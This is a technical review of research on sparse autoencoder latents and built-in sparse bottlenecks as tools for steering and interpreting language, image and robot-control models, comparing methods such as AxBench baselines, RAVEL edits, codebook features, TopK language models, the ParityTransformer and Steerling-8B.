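In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues reported that changing SAE latents could steer a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet, in ways that matched the latents' descriptions. One latent responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge and to pictures of it, although the SAE had been trained only on text. Others responded to neuroscience, tourist attractions and transport infrastructure. For each of these, the researchers set out to show that the concept was present when the latent was active and that changing the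 latent produced related behaviour. They also reported that latents representing deception, power-seeking, sycophancy and bias had causal effects on the model's output.

These results showed that changing a latent can have the intended effect in a large model. They are weaker evidence of how often such changes work, because Templeton and colleagues chose the main examples for their straightforward meanings. The researchers also acknowledged that they had no rigorous way to check whether the latents faithfully captured the model's computation. They warned readers not to infer too much from a latent for lying, since a model can represent the concept of lying, or be able to lie, without lying in practice.

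Later in 2024, Esin Durmus and others at Anthropic tried to use such latents to reduce social bias, in *Evaluating Feature Steering*. Arad and colleagues cite this study for the finding that the texts that activate a latent don't fully describe its effect on the output, so steering is less reliable when people choose latents by those texts. Wu and colleagues list it among several studies in which stronger control weakened the model's other abilities. Steering methods without SAEs had the same problem. At least one study, by Adam Karvonen and others, was more favourable, finding that SAEs offered the best available trade-off for stopping a model from writing regular expressions in its code.

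### AxBench

Wu and colleagues designed a broad test to compare SAEs with the ordinary ways of controlling a model. They used the instruction-following versions of Gemma 2 with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, testing two layers in each and 500 concepts per layer. They took the concepts from published descriptions of the latents in Google DeepMind's SAEs, so each concept had a latent that was supposed to represent it. This should have favoured the SAEs if the descriptions were right.

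For the other methods, a language model wrote 144 labelled training examples per concept, half with the concept and half without. Each example cost less than $0.00006 to generate. The simplest method, difference in means, subtracts the average activation of the examples without the concept from the average of those with it, and steers along the difference. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, learns one direction that both detects and produces the concept. LoRA and LoReFT fine-tune the model by training a small number of added weights on the examples with the concept. For the prompting baseline, a language model wrote an instruction telling Gemma to include the concept.

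Each concept had ten test instructions, five for choosing the steering strength and five for measuring the result. Arad and colleagues reproduce the scores, which have a maximum of 2, for the 9-billion-parameter model.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference in means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
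| SAE, latent chosen by its description | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.186 | 0.143 |

The SAEs came last at both layers. At layer 20, even subtracting two averages worked considerably better. For the version in the last row, Wu and colleagues ignored the published descriptions and chose the latent whose activity best separated examples with the concept from those without it. This should have avoided any errors from wrong descriptions, yet the scores hardly changed. So either the SAEs had no good steering direction for most of these concepts, or the latent that detects a concept best is often the wrong one for producing it.

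### Latents that detect and latents that produce

Arad and colleagues argue for the second explanation. They pass a latent's direction through the model's final layer, a technique called the logit lens, and list the 20 words that the direction most directly promotes. They then compute two scores. For the input score, they take the words that most strongly activate the latent and calculate what share of them are also on this list.

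The output score measures what happens when someone raises the latent. The model reads the neutral phrase "In my experience," with the latent turned up, and the experimenter finds the listed word that now ranks highest among the model's predictions. If that word has rank r in a vocabulary of V words and probability p, then

P = (1 − r/V) × p

and the output score is P with steering minus P without it. The hair latent scores 0.81 out of a possible 1.

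A latent for the word "primary" shows the opposite pattern, with an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. When the latent was raised to medium strength, the model wrote about a teacher. At high strength, it repeated "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". The latent seems to carry information to later layers about the word just processed, so raising it changes what comes next without producing "primary" itself.

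Arad and colleagues measured 100 random latents from each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. In the first half of each model, most latents had high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed, and latents in the middle tended to score low on both. The few latents that scored high on both often produced words associated with the target instead of the target itself, such as "lenses" for a latent whose top word was "contact".

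Steered texts contained more of a latent's 20 listed words if its output score was high. Without selection, texts averaged 0.5 to 0.6 listed words. Keeping only latents with an output score of at least 0.9 raised the average to between 1.1 and 1.4, while keeping random sets of the same size made no significant difference. This test is partly circular because the same 20 words define both the score and success. AxBench is a more independent check because a language model judges whether the concept is present.

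On AxBench, Arad and colleagues reported scores of 0.546 at layer 20 and 0.470 at layer 31 after discarding latents with an output score below 0.1. These are roughly three times the original SAE scores and close to those of LoRA. But their own run without selection had already reached 0.293 and 0.387, so selection improved the score by 86% at layer 20 and only 21% at layer 31. The rest of the gain over the original SAE scores came from differences in the experiment, which used a different judge and different instructions.

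Averaging over the surviving latents also makes the task easier, because removing a latent with a low output score removes its concept too, whereas LoRA and the other baselines were tested on all 500 concepts. The output score needs no labelled examples and takes about six seconds per latent on one graphics processor. It is therefore a quick way to avoid useless latents, but it doesn't supply better ones for the concepts it removes.

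This filter did less well in a later test on *AxBench* concepts. *From Input to Output* (2026) uses a new filter, in which a language model reads descriptions of a latent's inputs and effects and judges whether the latent will steer well. The experiment used 500 concepts at layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and compared average scores as each filter grew stricter. The new filter did 30.5% better than the output score and 23.2% better than no filter, which implies that filtering by output score was about 6% worse than keeping every latent. How useful the output score is therefore seems to depend on the model and layer.

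### Choosing latents with labelled posts

Jørgensen and Hansen replied to *AxBench* in May 2026 with a different way of finding latents. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, on subjects from cooking to physics, and used the posters' own tags as labels. For each latent, they measured the share of words in a post that activated it. A latent that was active on many words in posts tagged "baseball" and on few words elsewhere was a candidate latent for baseball.

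They considered only tags that occurred at least 50 times, discarded latents with an output score below 0.001, and kept the 50 best matches from each forum. They then tried 20 strengths for each latent on 20 instructions, using cross-validation to score each instruction at a strength chosen using other instructions. They again used Gemma 2 9B, but with larger SAEs of about 131,000 latents at layers 17 and 32, with only 10 or 11 latents active per token.

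For several forums, the *AxBench* score matched the LoRA reference. The layer 17 results are more credible because the method was not tuned on that layer. Prompting still did better. The claim in the paper's full title, that SAEs can outperform simple baselines, holds for difference in means but not for prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen point out that prompting has an advantage because developers trained the model to follow instructions.

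Part of the improvement came from easier concepts. Prompting scores rose too, probably because a tag such as "baseball" is easier to act on than a latent's long automatic description. Easier concepts can't explain all of the improvement, because the gap between prompting and SAE steering in the concept rating almost closed. The chosen latents also steered better than random ones when both kept their original descriptions, so the method found better latents as well as better names for them.

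The comparison with LoRA is still uneven. LoRA was scored on 500 concepts that others had chosen in advance, while the SAE procedure kept whichever concepts best matched a latent. This shows that an SAE contains some good controls, but a user who needs a particular one may not find it. Labelling the latents also took far more data than the 144 examples per concept in *AxBench*, although people had already written the tags for another purpose.

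Removing the output score made only a modest difference, so latents that matched the tags well usually had the right effect without it. This seems to conflict with the *AxBench* result that choosing latents by labelled examples didn't help. The two studies used different datasets, SAEs and selection rules, and it isn't clear which of these differences matters. SAEs with many more active latents steered about as well as the sparsest ones, which suggests that very high sparsity isn't necessary for control.

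Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as controlled damage to the model, more useful for checking what a latent does than for use in a product. The method also did not steer Llama 3.1 8B well with a different collection of SAEs, so its success may not extend far beyond Gemma.

### Changing one attribute while others stay fixed

*AxBench* would not detect a politeness latent that also made letters mention refunds, as long as the replies stayed fluent and relevant. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests for this kind of side effect using facts about cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, objects and occupations. A city, for example, has a country, language, continent, time zone, latitude and longitude, and the aim is to change one of these attributes in the model's activations without changing the others.

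Suppose the model reads "Paris is in the continent of". The experimenter also runs the model on a sentence about Tokyo, copies the part of the activation that supposedly represents the continent, and inserts it into the run on Paris. The model should now answer "Asia". With the same edit, it should still answer "French" when prompted for the language people speak in Paris. The Cause score is the share of prompts on which the target attribute changes correctly, the Iso score is the share on which the other attributes stay the same, and the overall score is their average.

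Ordinary steering can push activations to values that no text would produce. Copying values from a real input avoids this problem. Copying also means the method succeeds only if the copied latents hold the information the model uses.

Huang and colleagues trained SAEs with an L1 penalty and 16,384 latents on activations from Llama 2 7B. For each attribute, they trained a classifier on the code and selected the latents with large enough classifier weights. On cities and other items absent from training, the SAE's overall score was 48.6%. Replacing the whole activation scored 40.5%, and principal component analysis scored 39.5%, so the SAE separated the attributes to some extent. The best method, which uses examples of the correct answers after each edit to search directly for a subspace that changes one attribute and preserves the rest, scored 60.1%. On new prompt wordings the gap was wider,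 with the SAE at 46.8% and the best method at 65.6%.

Some of this gap is unsurprising, because the best method was trained on the objective that the test measures. The SAE also adds reconstruction error to every edit, whereas the other methods can convert activations to their own representation and back without loss. But a method that selected ordinary dimensions of the activation, again with supervision, also scored slightly higher than the SAE, at 52.2% and 49.8%.

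This test intervenes on groups of latents. Huang and colleagues tried sets ranging from about 1% of the available dimensions to about half, and even 1% of the SAE's latents is more than 160. Larger sets generally changed the target attribute more often but disturbed other attributes more. The scores therefore don't show that any single latent controls an attribute.

Every method, including all five supervised ones, had trouble separating country from language and latitude from longitude. If the model itself stores two attributes together, no choice of latents at that point in the model can control them independently.

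### Editing a known circuit

A better-understood behaviour allows a closer comparison. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, predicts "Mary". Earlier work had identified the group of attention heads, components that move information between words, that performs this task. The heads use three attributes: the name that occurs once, the name that occurs twice, and which of the two comes first. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) built a dictionary from these attributes to compare with SAEs.

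The supervised dictionary has one direction for each value of each attribute. For "the name that occurs once is Mary", the direction is the average activation over all such sentences minus the average over all sentences. To change Mary to John, the experimenters subtract the direction for Mary and add the direction for John. An edit succeeds if the model then predicts the same next word as it does when given the activation from a real sentence with the new name. The experimenters edited whole groups of heads at once to get a clear effect.

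For an SAE, the matching edit removes one active latent and adds another. Success alone would not show that the latents represent separate attributes. An SAE with about 100,000 latents could have one for every combination of names and order, so that swapping one latent would replace the entire sentence's information. Makelov and colleagues therefore also measured how much of the activation each edit removed. If latent i has value fᵢ and direction uᵢ, and v is the reconstruction without its constant term, the latent's share is

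(fᵢuᵢ · v) / ‖v‖²

and the shares of all active latents add up to 1. A good edit changes the prediction correctly while removing no more than the supervised edit does.

SAEs with an ordinary L1 penalty did much worse than the supervised dictionary. Gated SAEs came closer, and TopK SAEs with three active latents were competitive with it. This is one of the clearest cases where changing the sparsity method improved control as well as reconstruction. When Makelov and colleagues froze the decoder directions at their random starting values, the edits were significantly worse, so training had found useful directions.

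The best results came when the experimenters chose latents by how closely the edit would reproduce the target activation. This requires already having a sentence with the desired attribute and its activations. The experimenters also chose latents by meaning, taking those whose activity best matched the old and new names. The SAEs did less well with this method, which is closer to how someone would use an interpretable code.

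The SAEs that succeeded were also trained only on sentences of this one type, and their number of active latents matched the three known attributes. L1 SAEs trained on general web text did even worse at these edits than the L1 SAEs trained on the task. The experiment therefore shows that sparse latents can separate and control a few attributes under favourable conditions, but finding the same controls in a general-purpose SAE is harder.

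### How often meaning and control coincide

Unlike these studies, *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues, CVPR 2026) counts how many latents in a large dictionary are both easy to interpret and useful for steering. It covers all 65,536 latents of an SAE trained on CLIP, a model that encodes images. An automatic tool gave each latent the name that best fit the images activating it, and the latent's interpretability score was how well that name fit.

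They scored steerability with LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images by passing CLIP's activations to a language model. They showed it a blank white image, set one latent to a fixed high value, and asked for a one-word description. The score was the similarity in meaning between that word and the latent's name. A latent named "dishwasher" made the model answer "dishwasher", while one named "file cabinet" made it answer "fax".

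Only 18.84% of latents were above average in both interpretability and steerability. Another 19.87% were above average only in interpretability, 25.03% only in steerability, and 36.26% in neither. The two properties were weakly related. Of the latents with above-average interpretability, 49% also steered better than average, compared with 41% of the others. If the properties were unrelated, 17% of latents would have been above average in both, slightly less than the actual share. Because the cutoffs are averages, these figures don't measure what share of latents is good enough for practical use.

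The dictionary also had no latent for 27% and 45% of the concepts on two lists related to ImageNet, the image collection on which the SAE had trained. Kulkarni and colleagues addressed both problems by deleting the latents with the lowest combined scores, keeping 30,000, and adding new latents for missing concepts that a user names. A separate version of CLIP estimates how strongly each named concept is present in an image, so nobody has to label images by hand. The new latents are trained to match these estimates and to help reconstruct the activations. A further training term encourages them to still match the estimates when the reconstruction is encoded again.

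Across three combinations of models, the resulting SAE was on average 32.1% more interpretable and 14.5% more steerable than the original. The first steering test sets all latents except the steered one to zero, and the second keeps them at their values for the white image.

| Latents | Interpretability | Steering, others at zero | Steering, white image |
|---|---|---|---|
| All original latents | 0.154 | 0.198 | 0.203 |
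| Deleted | 0.084 | 0.144 | 0.162 |
| Kept | 0.238 | 0.263 | 0.252 |
| Added concepts | 0.323 | 0.231 | 0.219 |
| Final SAE (kept and added) | 0.244 | 0.261 | 0.250 |

Nearly all the improvement in the averages came from deleting poor latents. Adding the concepts raised average interpretability from 0.238 to 0.244 and slightly lowered steerability. The additions are still useful because they cover concepts the SAE lacked and steer better than its average latent. But training latents to match a concept helped interpretability more than steerability. The steering scores measure only the intended effect, so a latent that produced the right word could still disturb the description of a real image in other ways.

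### Several latents at once

If no single latent gives enough control, one might raise the activations of several. Choosing them is difficult because ranking latents by apparent relevance doesn't reliably predict their effects. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) tested several selection methods on three tasks and found that no method's success rose steadily with the number of latents. Past some point, latents with little effect or the wrong effect outweighed the useful ones.

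A robotics study avoided fixed strengths by training a second network to set them. Das, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Multirobot Behavior via Closed-Loop Affine Activation Editing*, started with a finished policy that flies eight quadrotors, small four-rotor drones, to their goals without collisions. They trained an SAE with an L1 penalty on one of its layers and selected a small set of latents whose activity correlated with the behaviour they wanted to change. At every time step, the second network gives each selected latent a gain m and an offset c, and the new value is

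z′ = mz + c

The original policy never changes. The second network learns by trial and error in simulation, separately for each behaviour. In one task, the drones had to follow a given velocity, and in another, groups of four had to fly in a square. The table gives averages over 1,000 simulated environments.

| Edit | Velocity error (m/s) | Flights without collision | Formation error | Flights without collision |
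|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.322 | 99.0% | 0.280 | 99.5% |
| One latent, fixed strength | 0.305 | 99.0% | 0.466 | 22.3% |
| Several latents, gains only | 0.318 | 98.8% | 0.276 | 99.2% |
| Several latents, offsets only | 0.129 | 80.6% | 0.096 | 76.4% |
| Several latents, both | 0.085 | 98.7% | 0.086 | 98.5% |

Pushing one latent by a constant amount barely helped with velocity, and it worsened the formation and caused collisions in most flights. Editing several latents together achieved both tasks with few side effects. The same method cut the drones' exposure to surveillance cameras by about two thirds, although the original policy had never encountered cameras. It also ran on real quadrotors in the formation task.

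This is good evidence that SAE latents can serve as controls outside language, but weak evidence that each latent controls one behaviour. The second network could combine the latents in any way that earned a reward, and the reward heavily penalised crashes. The low collision rate may therefore come from learning to cancel side effects. In the camera task, the selected latents could not have represented cameras, so Das and colleagues picked latents related to sideways motion, speed and clearance from obstacles. The second network learned to use these to stay out of view.

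They also tested whether the SAE was necessary. When the second network edited all 30 dimensions of the layer directly, the formation error rose to 0.797 and only 66.6% of flights avoided collisions. Inserting the SAE without any steering left performance almost unchanged, so the gains came from the edits. But removing the SAE also removed the selection step, which had limited the second network to a few relevant quantities. A small set of ordinary dimensions, chosen by the same correlations, might have worked as well.

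## Models trained with a sparse bottleneck inside

A model doesn't use the sparse code that a post-hoc SAE learns from its activations, so nothing in the model corrects latents that divide its computation wrongly. Building the bottleneck into the model is supposed to fix this, because later layers can use only the information in the sparse code.

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, measured how closely a post-hoc SAE recovers known directions. They trained a small language model on children's stories. One part of each layer had 8,192 neurons, with all but the eight most active set to zero, so that part's output was exactly a sum of eight known directions. They then trained an SAE on these outputs, with the correct numbers of total and active latents. Its normalised reconstruction error was under 4%, but the average cosine similarity between a true direction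 and the closest SAE direction was only 0.465, so good reconstruction again did not guarantee that the SAE had learned the right dictionary.

Building a sparse bottleneck into a model is meant to make the latents part of the model's computation. This works only if the information goes through the bottleneck, which depends on where it is placed. Even then, a latent may not have a single meaning, because later layers can use one that mixes French with politeness as easily as one that represents only French.

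The language models in this section are also poor evidence about L1 penalties, because they all limit the number of active latents directly, which avoids the scale loophole.

### Paths round the bottleneck

The models in this section are transformers, the standard architecture for language models. For each token, a transformer keeps a vector called the residual stream. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. Both parts read the stream and add their results to it, so every later layer can use what an earlier layer added.

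If each MLP in the letter model reads its input through a sparse code, setting the politeness latent to zero in one code removes information about politeness only from that MLP's input. The residual stream still carries the information to later layers, and attention can copy it to other tokens, so the letter may stay polite. For the same reason, an inactive politeness latent in one code doesn't show that the model is ignoring politeness.

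To protect performance, some designers also leave the last layers dense, so no sparse code describes what those layers do with their input. Others add a residual channel that restores information missing from the code, so the output can depend on information that appears in no latent.

### Latents that are either on or off

*Codebook Features* (Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman, 2023) was an early step towards sparse language models of this kind. Its method gives each chosen part of a transformer a codebook, which is a list of learned vectors. It then replaces the part's activation with the sum of the k vectors closest to it in direction. In the terms used here, each vector is the dictionary direction of a latent that can only be 0 or 1, so the model can't pass on extra information by varying a latent's strength.

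Tamkin and colleagues added codebooks to already trained models, then trained the models further. The comparison between activations and codebook vectors ignores vector length, which tended to grow during training and make it unstable. A reconstruction loss keeps the codebook vectors close to the activations they replace.

The first test used data with known factors. A simple machine with 100 states, each of which could be followed by any of ten others, produced sequences of two-digit numbers. Tamkin and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer on these sequences and allowed one active latent per codebook. Single latents identified states with an average precision of 97.1%, compared with 70.5% for the best neuron at the same recall. When the researchers replaced the current state's latents in every MLP layer with those for another state, the model's predictions moved almost entirely to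 the new state's successors.

Replacing the latent in only one MLP layer had a much smaller effect, because the other MLP layers also carried the state. With the tight bottleneck, the model made valid transitions only 64% of the time, compared with 97% for the original model. Allowing 128 active latents per codebook raised this to 96%.

For ordinary text, Tamkin and colleagues used a 410-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia articles, with a codebook on every attention head and eight active latents in each. They found latents that were active on most of a text about a topic, then switched them on for every token while the model generated text. A topic latent replaced the least similar of the eight active latents in its head in the milder intervention, and all eight in the stronger one. The table shows the percentage of generated texts that mentioned the topic, according to a simple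 word-based classifier.

| Topic | No steering | One latent per head replaced | All eight replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video games | 2.5% | 55% | 75% |
| Football | 7.5% | 47.5% | 95% |
| Films | 27.5% | 42.5% | 90% |
| Songs | 20% | 32.5% | 85% |

The sparse code clearly affected the output, but each intervention used 4 to 18 topic latents at once. The strong version also discarded everything else the affected heads would have contributed, and the test didn't measure what the texts lost as a result. These experiments therefore show that groups of latents can control a topic, which is a weaker result than showing that one latent controls one behaviour.

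The codebooks left the residual stream intact, and in this version the MLPs had no codebooks. Even so, the model's loss rose from 2.41 to 2.74. An ordinary model with 160 million parameters had a loss of 2.72, so the bottleneck hurt performance about as much as removing 60% of the parameters.

### A sparse hidden state

In *TopK Language Models*, Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025) applied the TopK rule to the hidden state, the vector that each layer passes to the next, and kept 64 of its 1,024 or 2,048 entries. Each dimension of the hidden state serves as a latent, so there is no separate dictionary. A language model probably needs to represent far more than 2,048 factors, so many latents must either mix factors or work in combination.

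A model that was this sparse from the start trained badly, so Takahashi and colleagues introduced the constraint gradually. During the first fifth of training, each layer's output was

y = αf(x) + (1 − α)TopK(f(x))

where f(x) is the dense output and α falls steadily from 1 to 0. When α is 0.5, an entry outside the top 64 still passes on half its value.

They also left the last two layers dense. In an eight-layer model, perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 19.40 with every layer sparse and 16.13 with the last two dense. An ordinary model of the same size reached 14.67. The dense layers take a sparse code as input, but their computation is no easier to interpret than that of any other transformer.

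Because each dimension in this design keeps the same index across layers and throughout training, Takahashi and colleagues could watch dimension 894 become selective for the word "work", first in the lower layers and later in nearly all of them. With a post-hoc SAE, they would have had to train a new dictionary at each stage and match latents across dictionaries.

In the steering experiments, Takahashi and colleagues changed one latent at a time, adding a constant to it at every token while the model continued the phrase "Once upon a time,". Raising the "work" latent produced a passage about a power plant and an engine that soon became repetitive. Raising a latent for numbers produced a string of number words with almost no grammar, while the examples for history and science read more naturally. The team chose these latents for their narrow responses, named them by hand and reported no success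 rates. The examples show that some single latents have recognisable effects, but not how many do or what else changes.

Across all latents, activity was concentrated on fewer words than in an ordinary model. Some of this difference may be automatic, because a latent that is zero for most tokens has fewer words to be active on.

The constraint also made performance much worse. The table compares the largest TopK model with an ordinary model of the same width and depth, trained on the same 20 billion tokens.

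| Test | Ordinary model | TopK model |
|---|---|---|
| Validation perplexity (lower is better) | 9.33 | 11.63 |
| WikiText perplexity (lower is better) | 11.73 | 21.98 |
| ARC-Easy, school science questions | 64.06% | 32.62% |
| ARC-Challenge, harder science questions | 29.52% | 21.42% |
| HellaSwag, choosing a sensible continuation | 37.49% | 27.90% |
| LAMBADA, predicting the last word of a passage | 38.81% | 35.11% |
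| WinoGrande, working out what a pronoun refers to | 53.20% | 52.33% |
| OpenBookQA, elementary science questions | 25.40% | 27.80% |

In Takahashi and colleagues' results, the TopK model lost roughly four fifths of the ordinary model's advantage over chance on ARC-Easy, where guessing gives about 25%. Even the smallest ordinary model, with half the width and a third of the layers, scored 50%. These results contradict the paper's conclusion that the constraint "does not materially degrade language-model performance". The tests on which the TopK and ordinary models look similar include WinoGrande and OpenBookQA, where both scored close to chance and so had little performance to lose.

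### A dictionary computed from a formula

Much wider codes would leave more room for one factor per latent, but adding a conventional TopK bottleneck with 32,768 latents to every layer would increase a model from 1.3 billion to 4.5 billion parameters and make each training step about three times slower. Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, avoid most of the added parameters and training time by computing the dictionary directions as needed instead of learning and storing them.

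In the ParityTransformer, each latent has a number, written in binary. Every coordinate of a latent's direction is either +1/√d or −1/√d, where d is the width of the residual stream. Each coordinate uses a fixed subset of the binary digits, and it is positive if that subset contains an even number of ones and negative if it contains an odd number. Latent 5, for example, is 101 in binary, so a coordinate that uses the first and third digits is positive, while a coordinate that uses the first and second is negative.

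Mack and colleagues chose the subsets with a method from the theory of error-correcting codes. It guarantees that the inner product of any two different directions is at most

2/√d + 1/d

in absolute value, which is about 0.04 when d is 2,048. The inner product would be 0 for perpendicular directions and 1 for identical ones. The first d latents don't use the formula. Their directions are simply the ordinary dimensions of the stream.

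The ParityTransformer has to adapt to a dictionary fixed before training. Mack and colleagues hypothesise that any set of nearly perpendicular directions will produce interpretable latents if the model can use only a few of them at a time.

#### Choosing the active latents

Comparing the activation with every latent would still take a lot of computation, so the encoder searches in stages. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, it first reads the 2,048 ordinary dimensions and keeps the 16 with the highest scores. Each of these has a fixed list of children on the next level. The encoder scores only those children and keeps the 32 with the highest scores, for a total of 48 active latents per token. A smaller version with a third level gives every parent 256 children, so it scores at most 4,096 second-level latents per token.

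In early experiments, up to 90% of latents died. To prevent this, the encoder compares each latent's score with the running average and spread of that latent's scores, which gives rarely used latents a fair chance of selection.

Latents in this model can be negative. Mack and colleagues found that a latent's positive and negative values usually corresponded to unrelated concepts, so they split each latent into positive and negative parts before analysing it. Without the split, most latents would have had at least two meanings.

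The bottlenecks sit at the input of each MLP, so an MLP can act only on what the sparse code contains. Attention still reads the dense residual stream, which carries information past every bottleneck. When Mack and colleagues also put bottlenecks before attention, the loss was similar but the latents were harder to interpret.

#### Flipping answers and steering

The main comparison was with post-hoc SAEs on a dense model that had almost the same validation loss. Following the circuit-editing protocol of Makelov and colleagues, the experimenters changed one, two or four latents and checked whether the model switched to another answer. They used three tasks:

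- naming the person who receives an object, in sentences like the one about Mary and John;
- continuing "The nurse said that" with "he" or "she";
- completing a date range, such as "The war lasted from 1743 to 17", with a later year.

The ParityTransformer needed fewer edits than four kinds of SAE on all three tasks. Its advantage was smallest on the first task, which depends mainly on attention, where the model has no bottleneck.

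The method of counting edits probably exaggerates this advantage. One edit could swap an active latent for a different one in the ParityTransformer, but in an SAE it could change only one latent's value, so the same swap took two edits. The date task also had only 17 to 23 usable sentence pairs. The edited activation replaced the residual stream after the whole layer, so the test didn't isolate the route from the sparse code through the MLP, and the case for a built-in bottleneck depends on that route.

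To test steering, Mack and colleagues took 100 concepts and found the latents that were more active on texts about each one. They raised each concept's latents together while the model continued 30 news openings, and a language model rated the continuations from 0 to 2 for concept and fluency. The ParityTransformer reached an average concept rating of about 0.23, compared with 0.18 for the SAE, and its fluency declined more slowly as steering strength increased. Both concept ratings are very low, since a 0.5 under the judge's instructions means "very subtle hints" of the concept. The comparison used the better steering method for each model, which acted on many layers in the ParityTransformer but only one with the SAE.

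Mack and colleagues suggest that later bottlenecks protect fluency by discarding the unnatural parts of an edit. If so, a built-in bottleneck has a benefit that doesn't depend on each latent having one meaning.

On SAEBench, a collection of tests for SAEs, the ParityTransformer did better than TopK and nested SAEs at identifying known categories from a few latents. It also showed almost no feature absorption. The staged search may help, because a latent below the first level can be active only if one of its parents is. However, the ParityTransformer did worse than both on AutoInterp, which tests how well a short description predicts a latent's activity, so the latents that the model itself uses were harder to describe than those of an SAE added afterwards.

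#### The price

The 1.3-billion-parameter ParityTransformer reached about the same loss after 20 billion training tokens as a dense model did after 3 billion, a ratio of 6.7. At 200 million parameters, the ratio was 9.4. The ParityTransformer also took 1.22 times as long as the dense model to process each token at the larger size, and 1.47 times as long at the smaller.

Mack and colleagues estimate that training takes 8 to 14 times as much compute as for a dense model at the 1.3-billion-parameter scale. Multiplying the two ratios gives 8.2 for the larger model and 13.8 for the smaller one, so the upper end of the range seems to come from the smaller model. Both are far below the 100 to 1,000 times that they quote for weight-sparse transformers, whose weights are mostly zero.

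The comparison holds loss constant, so it doesn't measure how much better a dense model would be with the same budget. The version used in the interpretability tests also had extra training terms and scored lower than the dense model on LAMBADA, at 26.4% against 29.3%.

### Labelled concepts and Steerling-8B

Another approach is to decide in advance what each latent should mean. Pang Wei Koh and others introduced concept bottleneck models for classification in 2020. These models predict concepts named by people, then compute an answer from those predictions. For example, a mail-sorting model could predict whether a letter is in French, whether it is polite and whether it is about a refund, then use these three predictions to choose a department. Labelled examples give each latent its meaning, so the code doesn't have to be sparse.

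A labelled latent can carry more information than its name suggests. If the answer depends on a concept that has no label, the model can learn to encode that concept in small variations of the labelled latents, a problem known as concept leakage. A latent called "sports", for instance, might also carry information about gender. One remedy is to train the final step on the true concept labels instead of the predicted values. Later generative models added unlabelled latents for concepts the labels don't cover.

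In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), Madsen, Ismail and colleagues applied both ideas to Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model that writes by filling in masked tokens. Their annotation system labelled more than a trillion tokens of training text with concepts from a list of over 33,000. The model has a latent for each of these known concepts and three times as many latents for unknown concepts, which it learns without labels. An extra loss discourages the unknown latents from repeating what the known ones represent.

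The concept module sits between the last layer and the step that predicts words. It divides the last layer's vector, h, into three parts:

h̄ = k̂ + û + ε

Here k̂ is a weighted sum of the directions for known concepts, û is the corresponding sum for unknown concepts, and ε is the remainder. The model predicts words from h̄. Each part contributes separately to each word's score, so one can calculate exactly how much a concept raised or lowered that score.

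Steerling-8B had two main training stages, the first on 1.2 trillion tokens and the second on another 150 billion. In the second stage, Madsen and colleagues limited k̂ to the 32 most active known concepts and û to the 128 most active unknown ones.

#### The residual channel

The limit of 160 concepts restricts how many concepts an explanation can use, but because of ε it doesn't restrict how much information reaches the output. Since ε is defined as h − k̂ − û, substituting it into the equation gives h̄ = h. When the model is running normally, the prediction step therefore receives the same vector it would receive without the concept module. A post-hoc SAE has the same property when an experimenter adds its reconstruction error back.

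Training pushes information into the concepts by randomly dropping parts of ε, at a rate of 10% in the first stage and 30% in the second, so the model can't rely on ε completely. By the end of the second stage, the known concepts and the unknown, unlabelled ones together accounted for 87.6% of the total size of the contributions to a word's score. Madsen and colleagues tried removing ε altogether, but they kept it because the model lost too much capability without it.

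The module's position also leaves the rest of the transformer unconstrained. If Steerling-8B recommends a refund, the module can show which concepts favoured the word "refund" in the final vector, but the dense layers have already determined that a refund is appropriate.

#### Training the model to accept steering

Madsen and colleagues steer Steerling-8B by adding a concept's direction to the hidden state at several layers before the concept module. This changes the bottleneck's input, along with other parts of the computation before it. They scored the steering on 72 concepts with a version of the *AxBench* test that rates concept and quality from 0 to 2 and takes the harmonic mean of the two averages.

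| Model and method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| After first stage, no steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| After first stage, prompting | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| After first stage, steering | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| After second stage, steering | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

After the first stage, steering produced the concept more strongly than prompting did but damaged the text more. About a third of the concepts never became active in the module at any steering strength. The latents were not reliable controls, even though they had been part of the model throughout training and had human-readable labels. Madsen and colleagues attribute the failures to the model never having encountered such edits.

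They therefore inserted four short steering phases near the start of the second stage, using about 400 million tokens with token-level concept labels. In these phases, they added a concept's direction wherever the text expressed that concept. One new loss rewarded the model for activating the matching latent, and another rewarded it for predicting words typical of the concept.

#### Scaling and the gap to other models

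Madsen and colleagues also trained smaller models with and without the concept module, over a thousandfold range of computation. As models grew, they predicted concepts more accurately, kept known and unknown concepts more separate, and relied less on ε. Curves fitted to the small models predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, compared with an actual loss of 2.72. Madsen and colleagues conclude that interpretability worsens performance by a small amount that stays fixed as models grow.

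The improvement with scale looks steeper than it otherwise would because the concept list has a fixed size. The module made up about 89% of the parameters in a 10-million-parameter model but only 4% in Steerling-8B, which put the smallest models at an unusual disadvantage. These experiments also can't show that a strict bottleneck would hurt performance as little as this one does, because ε restores everything the concepts miss.

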